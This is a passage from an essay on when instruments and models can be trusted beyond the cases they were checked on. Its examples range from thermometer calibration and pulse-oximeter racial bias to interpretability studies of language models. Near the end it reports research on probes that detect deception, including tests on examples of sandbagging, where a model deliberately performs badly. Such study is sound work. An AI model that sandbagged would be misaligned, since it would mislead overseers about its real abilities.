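0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.22

where lower is better. The improvement looks small, but the difference between 80% and 40% would be about four times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Treatments with well-understood mechanisms may also have done better in earlier trials, so one group of reviewers should see only those earlier results and another should see the mechanisms as well, as in the proposed test of experts and formulas. The reviewers' guesses about which step would fail need scoring too. Someone who predicted in 1987 that the heart trial would fail because the drugs wouldn't suppress extra beats would have been right about the result but wrong about the mechanism.

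## What makes scientific instruments trustworthy: theory, calibration or agreement

Doctors could count deaths to find out whether the heart drugs worked. The first people to measure something with a new instrument often have no such check, because nobody knows the true values yet. They can still have three grounds for trusting the instrument. A *theory* of the instrument explains why its readings should follow the quantity it measures. *Calibration* means comparing its readings with known values and correcting for the differences. *Agreement* means that instruments that work in different ways give the same result.

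Theory is knowledge of a mechanism, and calibration produces a track record. Agreement is harder to classify. It can be checked without knowing the right answer, but it is weak evidence if the instruments are likely to have the same errors.

### Thermometers

People made thermometers by marking the liquid's level as 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then dividing the distance between the marks evenly. Thermometers with different liquids gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26, according to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name.

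Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. People want to know the temperature, X, but can see only the height of the liquid, Y. They need a law, X = f(Y), to infer X from Y. To discover f by experiment, they would have to know both X and Y in a range of cases, but they can't know X without a thermometer they already trust.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this problem by calculating X. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should produce a temperature halfway between the two, and that other proportions should produce other known temperatures. On his scale water boiled at 80 degrees, so the halfway point was 40. At that point mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. Supporters of two rival theories of heat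 rejected it. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used a theory that treated heat as a fluid, called caloric, to conclude that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is a true measure of temperature. His advice to use air thermometers turned out to be good, although the theory behind it was false because caloric doesn't exist.

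In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using hardly any theory of heat, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. If two of them give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong, because the bath can't have two temperatures at once. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but that people can't accept anything that violates it as a real property.

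Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed well up to 100 degrees. Above that, their readings depended on the kind of glass:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The readings of two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340 degrees. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers to measure temperatures above 100 degrees.

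The test was better at exposing bad thermometers than at identifying a correct one. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was right. If air expands unevenly as it warms, all air thermometers will share the error, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared mistakes. Regnault tried a thermometer filled with another gas, and it read about 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer near 320, so at least one of the two gases must expand unevenly. The test would have had no winner if several types had each been consistent but disagreed with one another. As NYU notes, Regnault tested only up to about 340 degrees, so anyone who used an air thermometer in a hotter furnace was extrapolating.

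Regnault even used mercury thermometers as parts of his air thermometers, to find the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air, mercury was accurate enough at the temperatures involved, and Regnault was testing the final readings, regardless of how he had arrived at them.

William Thomson later used a better theory, thermodynamics, to define temperature. He and James Joule found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this definition in practice, according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*. So scientists had good reason to prefer air thermometers before they had a correct theory of heat, but they needed that theory to show that the thermometers were accurate as well as consistent.

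### Microscopes

Biologists had good reason to distrust early microscopes. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow one in his laboratory, because the lenses blurred everything. As late as the 1860s scientists debated whether certain globules, which were in fact produced by the microscope, were part of living tissue. *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book by the philosopher Ian Hacking, discusses what changed.

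One of Hacking's examples comes from his own first experience in a laboratory. Electron microscopes show small dark dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, suspected that the microscope was creating them and expected to prove it. To find out, researchers put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares and photographed them with an electron microscope. They then stained the same slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed them with a light microscope. They used the letters to match the squares and found the same dots in the same places. Skaer changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

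Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for two unrelated physical processes to create the same false pattern. Suppose two microscopes that rely on such processes each produced dots in ten of 100 possible places, independently and at random. The chance of an exact match would be about one in 17 trillion.

The grid provides a different argument. Manufacturers draw it large in ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. People therefore know what the tiny grid should look like, and a dozen kinds of microscope show the right letters in the right squares. This is calibration against a known shape. Manufacturers also use microscopes to check that the shrinking has worked, but for this apparent circularity to undermine the argument, all the microscopes would have to turn some other shape into the same readable letters.

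Hacking thinks these arguments need little theory. People need theory to build a microscope, he says, but not to use one, and few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Scientists once thought the images from a field emission microscope were something like shadows of molecules. They later learned that the images came from diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves, but they trusted them as much as before.

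This is convincing about detailed optics, but the argument from coincidence still requires some knowledge of mechanisms. Agreement between two electron microscopes of the same design would have been much weaker evidence, and people know this because they know roughly how each kind of microscope forms an image. They also need to know how the specimen was prepared, because the same slices went under both microscopes and a speck that formed during preparation could appear in both pictures. Similarly, the grid shows that microscopes can reproduce small metal letters, but not that a dye leaves a living cell's structure intact.

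Hacking also points out that biologists can watch themselves inject fluid into a particular part of a cell, and can use biochemistry to confirm that structures which look different have different compositions. He says that confidence comes from many such modest generalisations rather than from one grand theory of the cell. A supporter of the reduction thesis could accept most of this, but the judgement that two microscopes don't share a source of error is about how the instruments work, not just how often each has been right.

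### The experimenter's regress

Comparing instruments with each other doesn't show which to trust when they disagree. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratories were vibrating as gravitational waves passed through them. Other physicists built similar detectors and found no waves. Weber's supporters and critics could each say that the other side's detectors were faulty.

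The sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. To know whether gravitational waves are strong enough to detect, physicists need a good detector. But to know whether a detector is good, they need to know whether it gives the right answer, and the right answer depends on whether there are waves to detect. Collins argued that experiments and logic alone couldn't break this circle, and that the physicists ended the dispute partly through social processes, such as judgements about who was competent.

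The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they had broken it largely by calibration. They could give a bar a small electrical push of known strength and see whether the detector registered it. The critics' method of analysis found these artificial pulses better than Weber's. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his own method was better at finding. The critics then analysed their data by his method too, and still found nothing. Weber had also made some plain mistakes. He once reported that his detector and another laboratory's had registered signals at the same moments, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the recordings were about four hours apart.

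Franklin's reply shows that the physicists had good reasons for their decision, but not all of those reasons came from calibration. Artificial pulses test how a detector responds to artificial pulses, so the physicists had to assume that a gravitational wave would move the bar in a similar way. Theories of gravity and of vibrating metal supported this extrapolation. Trying both methods of analysis made the conclusion depend less on the exact shape of the signal.

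### How a pulse oximeter works

Pulse oximeters are a harder case for anyone who trusts calibration, because manufacturers compared them with known values from the start. Nurses clip them to patients' fingers to estimate *oxygen saturation*, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A laboratory can measure this share in blood drawn from an artery, but drawing the blood is slower and more painful.

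The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs about ten times as much red light as haemoglobin with oxygen, but less infrared. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so slightly less light gets through. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the result for red by the result for infrared:

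R = (pulsing red / steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but they absorb nearly the same amount throughout the heartbeat. If pigment in the skin blocks half of the red light, it halves both the pulsing part and the steady part, so R stays the same. In the simplest theory, R therefore depends only on the arterial blood:

R = [S·a + (1 − S)·b] / [S·c + (1 − S)·d]

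Here S is the oxygen saturation, a and b measure how strongly haemoglobin with and without oxygen absorbs red light, and c and d do the same for infrared. With standard laboratory values for these four numbers, an R of 1 implies a saturation of about 74%.

But when real devices measure an R of 1, the saturation is usually about 85%. The formula treats the finger as if it were a clear liquid, whereas real tissue scatters light, and scatters the two colours differently. Manufacturers therefore get the final step from experiments. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and take samples of arterial blood. The manufacturer then fits a curve that turns R into saturation. A common approximation is

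saturation (%) ≈ 110 − 25R

Researchers usually stop at a saturation of about 70%, because going lower would be dangerous, so any reading below that is an extrapolation.

### What the calibration missed

In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of each reading. Among readings of 92 to 96%, which might reassure a doctor, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%.

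| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

So the devices missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation made almost no difference. Someone looking only at the combined Michigan figures would have found an error rate of 5.3%, much closer to the rate for white patients because they supplied most of the measurements.

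*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, warns that a hospital might send a Black patient home with an oxygen reading of 92% when the patient's true level is dangerously low. But a review of the research, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too little evidence to say firmly how much the racial difference in missed cases affects patients' health.

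Even a device's record on the same patient may not help much. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* studied patients in US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019. If a white patient's reading had recently matched a blood test, doctors could be fairly confident that the patient's oxygen saturation wasn't below 88% when a later reading was normal. A recent match was less reassuring for Black patients, because the device's errors were larger on average and also varied more.

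These studies compared racial groups and didn't measure anyone's skin colour, which is one reason the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is cautious about the cause. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which is draft advice to manufacturers, says that laboratory studies suggest some devices are less accurate on dark skin, especially at low saturations. It also reports an expert panel's view that other factors, such as poor circulation, explain some of the difference. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment of Peripheral Blood*, a review of published studies, similarly found that the error associated with darker skin usually grows as the true saturation falls, which is when an accurate reading matters most.

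### Whether theory gave a warning

The simplest theory wrongly implied that skin pigment would cancel out. But manufacturers knew the theory was incomplete, because it gave 74% where their experiments gave about 85%. The correction came from measurements on volunteers' fingers, which was a reason to ask whether other people's fingers would need a different correction. Skin pigment was an obvious thing to check, because the device works by shining light through skin.

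More detailed physics suggests ways pigment could matter. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared. The red light covers a narrow range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones, so the light that reaches the blood has a slightly longer average wavelength than in a person with pale skin. Pigment also weakens the signal, so noise can affect the reading more.

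The effect on R wouldn't have to be large. By the approximation above, a patient with a true saturation of 87% should have an R of 0.92. If something lowers R to 0.72, the screen will show 92%. But nobody could have calculated the size of the error from these general facts. In Steel's terms, theory identified the stage at which people might differ, but researchers still had to make the comparison.

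They did make it, but not thoroughly enough. The FDA's draft cites a laboratory study from 2005 on how skin pigment affects accuracy at low saturation. In 2013 the agency recommended testing each new device on at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Two people are too few to measure an error that varies from person to person. The usual measure of accuracy can also hide a problem in a small group, because it pools everyone's errors by taking the square root of the average squared error. Suppose that a device has a typical random error of 2 points in all ten volunteers and also reads 5 points too high in two of them. Its overall error is

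√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × (2² + 5²)) = 3 points

which was just within the FDA's 2013 limit for finger sensors. The volunteers were also healthy, while many hospital patients have poor circulation, so the devices could meet two unfamiliar conditions in the same person.

Manufacturers didn't have to follow the recommendation, and many may not have done. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. That was up from 4.1% before the 2013 advice. (A manufacturer could have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary.)

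The 2025 draft recommends testing at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. FDA expects some devices already on sale may meet the new criteria. But the advice isn't final yet, and it would not be binding even in its final form. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the agency's advice on pulse oximeters only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the next twelve months.

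So researchers could use the theory to identify the right question, but they had to measure a wider range of people to answer it. The original calibration was accurate for people like the volunteers, but no one could tell from the fitted curve who counted as like them.

### Black holes

The calibration curve in a pulse oximeter has a single input, and physicists understand quite well what that input measures. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that scientists increasingly use instruments that learn much more of the process that turns data into results. The results then also depend on the training data and on choices by people who may know little about the subject. Žliobaitė adds that explaining why such an instrument gave a particular output may not show whether it measures the right thing.

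Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, nevertheless argue that astronomers can sometimes trust opaque algorithms even though nobody can check the target directly. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get nearly the resolution of a single dish as wide as the earth. But the gaps between the telescopes are large, so very different images can fit the same data. Imaging algorithms choose among them by adding assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth.

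To check that these assumptions weren't creating the result, the astronomers ran several algorithms with many different settings. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, they tuned some of the algorithms on simulated sources of various shapes, including a disk and a pair of blobs, so that they wouldn't be biased towards rings. The ring in the 2019 image appeared across the different methods. The astronomers don't trust features that change with the method, such as the positions of bright spots on a ring. None of these algorithms used neural networks. The 2019 image came from data collected in 2017, and the backlog has encouraged researchers to develop faster methods that use them.

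Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for trusting such methods. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases that their choices could introduce. For a familiar task, such as watching a known black hole change over time at the same resolution, the method must also do well against established results. For a new task, the method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

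To search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope photographs, researchers trained a neural network on 1,488 asteroid trails that volunteers had already found. The network marked 2,487 more possible trails, and scientists examined them and confirmed 1,701. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, because people could look at each photograph and reject the mistakes.

An example from cosmology shows why varied training data matter. Researchers trained a model to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy, and it was accurate to within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another set, and vice versa. If the researchers had tested the model only on the set it was trained on, they would have seen an excellent record and no sign of this failure.

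Doboszewski and Elder are more sceptical of PRIMO, an algorithm that produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how the fine details of such images tend to go with the broad ones, and it uses this to fill in details too small for the telescope to resolve. No other method can check those details. Agreement with the earlier image on the broad features is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations used a black hole mass that came partly from the earlier analysis of the same data. In PRIMO's favour, it could still reconstruct images of black holes, though less efficiently, when researchers trained it on random blobs instead of simulated black holes. This result is more reassuring about the broad shape than about the finest details.

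PRIMO isn't a neural network, and people can follow its calculations fairly well. The greater danger is that the simulations it was trained on may be wrong. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, astronomers compared simulations with eleven facts from observation, and none matched all of them. They can't tell whether the fault is in the physics, the computing or one of the observations. An algorithm trained on these simulations could reproduce their errors, however transparent it was.

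Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers have little need to make their algorithms interpretable if the other conditions hold. This fits well with computational reliabilism, and their examples support it for the inner workings of a network. But the condition for new tasks depends on knowing whether two methods are independent, and a record of agreement alone can't establish that. Two networks with different designs could agree only because they learned from the same faulty simulations. To discount their agreement, astronomers would have to know where the training data came from and what was wrong with them, but wouldn't have to look inside either network.

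## Whether the internals of AI models predict their behaviour on new inputs

Astronomers can often check an opaque algorithm's results against an independent method. People who use an AI model for something new may not have one, but they can sometimes look inside the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that this research has fallen behind the growth in what models can do. They think it's unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses.

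A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers, until the last layer produces the output. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all these numbers, called *activations*, but people mostly don't know what they stand for. If researchers work out part of the network's method on familiar inputs, they can test whether that knowledge predicts where the network will fail on inputs unlike its training data.

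### Reading the steps without knowing the answer

Neural networks may offer a way out of the extrapolator's circle, in which people seem to need the knowledge of the target that they lack. Researchers can run a network on a new input and record every step. The record doesn't show whether the network's answer is right, but researchers can use it to learn how the network produced that answer before anyone knows the correct one.

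In the example of the two classifiers for wolves and huskies, someone who has found the part of a classifier that responds to the animal's shape can give it a new photograph, alter that part and see whether the output changes. If the output depends on the background instead, they have a reason to distrust it, even if they can't tell wolves from huskies themselves.

This avoids the circularity, but it requires several assumptions. The steps researchers have found must be the ones that produce the network's correct answers on familiar inputs. The activations must represent the same things on new inputs, since a pattern that represents shape in ordinary photographs may represent something else in infrared ones. The rest of the network must also not interfere.

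The same steps must also still give correct answers. If a hospital stopped sending asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, a network trained on the old records would follow exactly the same steps for each patient, but its low risk scores for asthmatics would now be wrong, and nobody could discover this by looking inside the network.

### Checking for a known method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this approach on five tasks, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. In one task the model reads a sentence such as "Then, Ann and Tom were working at the shop. Ann decided to give a book to" and has to supply the name that appears only once. Earlier research had suggested how language models do this. The model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second,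 then gives the name in that position:

names in the sentence → position of the unrepeated name → answer

Huang and colleagues looked for where the model stores the position by running the model on pairs of sentences and copying part of the activations from one sentence into the other. If that part holds the position, the answer to the other sentence should change in a predictable way. They used a training procedure to search for the part that worked best, and included only sentences the model had answered correctly.

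Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, makes the same swap with a new sentence. Suppose the model answers "Tom" to the sentence above, which implies that the position is "second". The researchers take a sentence they have already checked, in which Eve and Sam are working and Sam gives something away, so that the right answer is "Eve". They copy the stored position from the new sentence into this one. If the model worked out the position in its usual way, its answer should switch from "Eve" to "Sam". They repeat this with k checked sentences and calculate

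score = (number of expected answers) / k

If 18 of 20 checked sentences produce the expected answer, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, and the method doesn't learn from examples of wrong answers, although the researchers used some when choosing settings such as which layers to examine.

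A high score doesn't guarantee a right answer. If the model computed the wrong position and then used it, the swap would transfer that position perfectly. Something similar may happen with common misconceptions. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) measures how much interference with a model's internals it took to change the model's answer. Right answers generally took more than wrong ones. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular errors, both kinds were unusually hard to change.

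### How well it worked

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar sentences in the names task, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.935 for the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer.

The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task, such as replacing common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets. They chose changes that made the model less accurate, so that there would be wrong answers to predict. They also tried a *probe*, a simple formula trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives each method's AUC on four of the ten altered tasks. For the confidence score, it uses the best of several versions.

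| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the unrepeated name | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
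| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 altered tasks, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

In the remaining task, the model had to name the country a city is in after seeing two example cities from a single country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89% accurate, and both its confidence and counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of its confidence fell to 0.74, but the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. So knowing the model's method was more useful when the change disrupted the model more.

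The advantage was much smaller where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law. Huang and colleagues knew roughly how the model selects a lettered option, but that doesn't show whether the model has learned any law. On the original exam questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, with an AUC of 0.810 against 0.785. On the reworded Harry Potter questions, the advantage of 0.033 was smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that even partial understanding improves predictions, but these results suggest the improvement can be very slight.

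The names task is good evidence for the mechanism view. The probe, trained on the model's right and wrong answers, was only slightly better than chance on the Chinese names. Even a probe that used the activations known to hold the position reached only 0.806. Counterfactual simulation, which relies on how the model produces its right answers, was nearly perfect. But the researchers chose changes that left the correct method the same, so they didn't test whether counterfactual simulation could detect a change like the one in the hospital's treatment of asthmatics.

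### The same method on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried Huang and colleagues' methods on a harder task. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct. The researchers checked these verdicts by running the programs. The models were poor judges, with accuracies between 57% and 74% with correct and incorrect programs weighted equally. Campos and colleagues wanted to predict which verdicts were right.

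They also used a *value probe*, a method from the earlier study that needs less computation than counterfactual simulation. It reads the part of the activations that controls the verdict, without copying it into another input. In Huang and colleagues' experiments the probe was usually less accurate than counterfactual simulation, but on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts the two did equally well.

When the researchers developed the methods on programs in one language and tested them on another, the AUC for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.76 to 0.67 with an ordinary probe, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 with both mechanism-based methods. This is a real advantage, but at an AUC of 0.73 a wrong verdict still outranks a right one in about 27% of comparisons. With gpt-oss, neither mechanism-based method was significantly better than the best alternative.

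The methods transferred less well to a different type of programming problem. The researchers developed them on competition puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use existing software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe and both mechanism-based methods did slightly worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.49. The model's own confidence did better, at 0.55. In the opposite direction, the mechanism-based methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, about as good as confidence at 0.67.

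Much of the mechanism-based methods' advantage with Qwen3-Coder came from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were often wrong. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the ordinary probe and the mechanism-based methods all had AUCs of about 0.62. The mechanism-based methods might therefore help someone decide which problems need more testing, but they would add little when deciding which verdicts on a single problem to believe.

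The researchers also found that part of a model can control its verdict without indicating whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the part they had identified produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But readings from that part predicted whether a verdict was right no better than readings from randomly chosen parts of the same size. Similarly, a mechanic can know every gear in a tide-predicting machine without knowing whether its predictions are right.

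### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether people can tell which of two rules a network has learned when both fit its training data equally well. This is a simple case of underspecification. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could learn either of these rules:

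- *Counting*: accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- *Nesting*: accept a string if the numbers are equal and, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

Every training string either passed both rules, like "(())", or failed both, like "())", so a network could classify them all correctly by following either rule. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like "())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

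The networks had one to three layers and differed in their training settings, random starting points and the order of their training data. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they behaved very differently from one another on the new ones. The answers of 66 networks matched the counting rule perfectly, while 28 networks gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Many others fell in between.

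Eighteen networks accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. None of them did this on familiar strings, where it would have caused many mistakes. Other networks seemed to go through a similar stage during training, so Li and colleagues suspect that these 18 still contained an early, crude method, which the rest of the network suppressed on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, this is the kind of interference that can make knowledge of a mechanism misleading, and no record of answers to familiar strings would have revealed it.

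To predict which rule each network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its *attention heads*, a standard component of language models that controls how much information the network takes from each position in its input. Using only familiar strings, they searched for heads that tracked where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. A network needs this information, in some form, to apply the nesting rule, so they guessed that networks with such a head would follow that rule.

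Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head gave the nesting rule's answer to most of the new strings, so the guess was usually right. The absence of a tracking head was a less reliable sign that a network would not follow the nesting rule, because about a third of the networks that mostly gave that rule's answer had no such head.

Li and colleagues also compared this method with two others. One used only a network's training settings and size. The other used general statistics about where the network's attention heads attended, without checking whether the heads tracked brackets. The table gives each method's AUC for predicting which networks would behave like those that follow the nesting rule. In every test, the researchers scored the predictions on networks they had set aside.

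| Basis for the prediction | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings and size | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When researchers had trained a new network much like earlier ones, the record of those earlier networks was the best guide to its behaviour on new inputs, and there was no need to examine its internals. When the training settings were new, that record was almost useless, but the internals still helped. General statistics about the internals did slightly better than the tracking heads, so internal measurements were useful even when researchers had not chosen them for their meaning.

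### A pattern that predicts the rule it weakens

If tracking heads help a network follow the nesting rule, disabling them should make it follow the rule less often. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a network to give equal attention to all earlier positions.

The result depended on the kind of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always gave more attention to positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as one would expect. *Sign-matching* heads gave those positions more attention only if the string also ended in such a position, and otherwise gave them less. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change. Sign-matching heads were therefore a sign that a network would follow the rule, even though they weakened its tendency to do so. Similarly, the extra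 heartbeats in the heart trial were a sign of danger but a poor target for treatment.

For this experiment, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring the violations on new ones, so a description of these heads that was correct for familiar strings would have been wrong for new ones.

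Disabling the attention patterns also reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on new ones, at 0.24. Disabling a part is a common way to test whether it matters, but a part that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may be very important on others.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that correctly moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit the training sentences. The presence of an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary predicted which models would follow the correct rule, with an AUC of 0.76. Disabling these heads changed almost nothing, so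 they apparently didn't affect whether a model followed the rule.

### What kind of knowledge made the prediction

Li and colleagues relied on a correlation across many trained networks, which is a kind of track record made up of networks instead of answers. Most earlier networks with a tracking head followed the nesting rule, so the next network with one probably will too. People can use this correlation without knowing what the head does, and they would often be wrong if they assumed that it helped carry out the rule.

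This is a problem for the mechanism view because information from inside the networks supported an extrapolation that their answers to familiar strings could not, and the researchers didn't need to understand how the parts produced the output. Someone who holds the record view could accept the result by counting internal measurements as part of the record. A defender of the mechanism view can reply that the researchers had to understand the nesting rule to think of looking for tracking heads. That is true, but the general statistics worked without this idea.

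The result doesn't support the strict reduction thesis either. Sign-matching heads weaken the nesting rule. Taken alone, this regularity about components wrongly suggests that networks with these heads are less likely to follow the rule. The right prediction comes from a regularity about whole networks. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that the heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, which would explain why they accompany the rule even though they weaken it.

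Counterfactual simulation is closer to what the mechanism view describes, because it depends on what a part of the model does and can be used without many similar networks. But people still need evidence that it works before they rely on it. So far that evidence comes from its results on other tasks and models, and the experiments on code show that success on one model may not carry over to another.

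A record like Li and colleagues' would also be hard to build for large models. Their bracket networks had at most about 153,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, whereas Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion. The researchers could train hundreds of small networks in about 25 hours of computing on an advanced chip, but nobody can train the largest language models hundreds of times to compare the results.

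### Features and probes that do not transfer

Many researchers hoped to find a model's working parts with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that redescribes the model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. People can often say what makes a feature active. If the features are the model's working parts, those found on one set of inputs should keep the same roles on another.

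Li and colleagues list evidence that a model's internals often don't predict its behaviour on new inputs. They cite studies showing that features which affect a model's behaviour on some data may not affect it on new data, including two from 2025 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team and by Kantamneni and others. The title of the DeepMind report announces negative results on practical tasks and a decision to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Another study they cite found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, which suggests that at least some features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model.

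Probes can have the same problem. Developers would like to use probes to detect deception, but have to train them on known examples and then rely on them for unknown ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested such probes on three sets of examples that differed from the training data. The patterns that the original probe relied on most seemed to reflect superficial features of its training examples. A probe restricted to a few suitable patterns could be nearly as accurate as one trained on the new examples.

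To find suitable patterns without using the new examples, Yoo and Skapars had a language model inspect the inputs that activated each pattern most and least, then rate whether the pattern seemed to represent deception in general. With the highest-rated patterns, the new probe closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on examples about insider trading, but only 25% on examples of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly. In this study, knowing what a pattern stood for helped to predict whether it would remain useful, but much more for insider trading than for sandbagging.

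### Predicting a particular mistake

The most direct way to test an account of a mechanism is to use it to find a mistake nobody has seen. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to start a new line in fixed-width text. This is harder than it sounds because a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, not as separate letters, so it has to keep track of how many characters each token contains.

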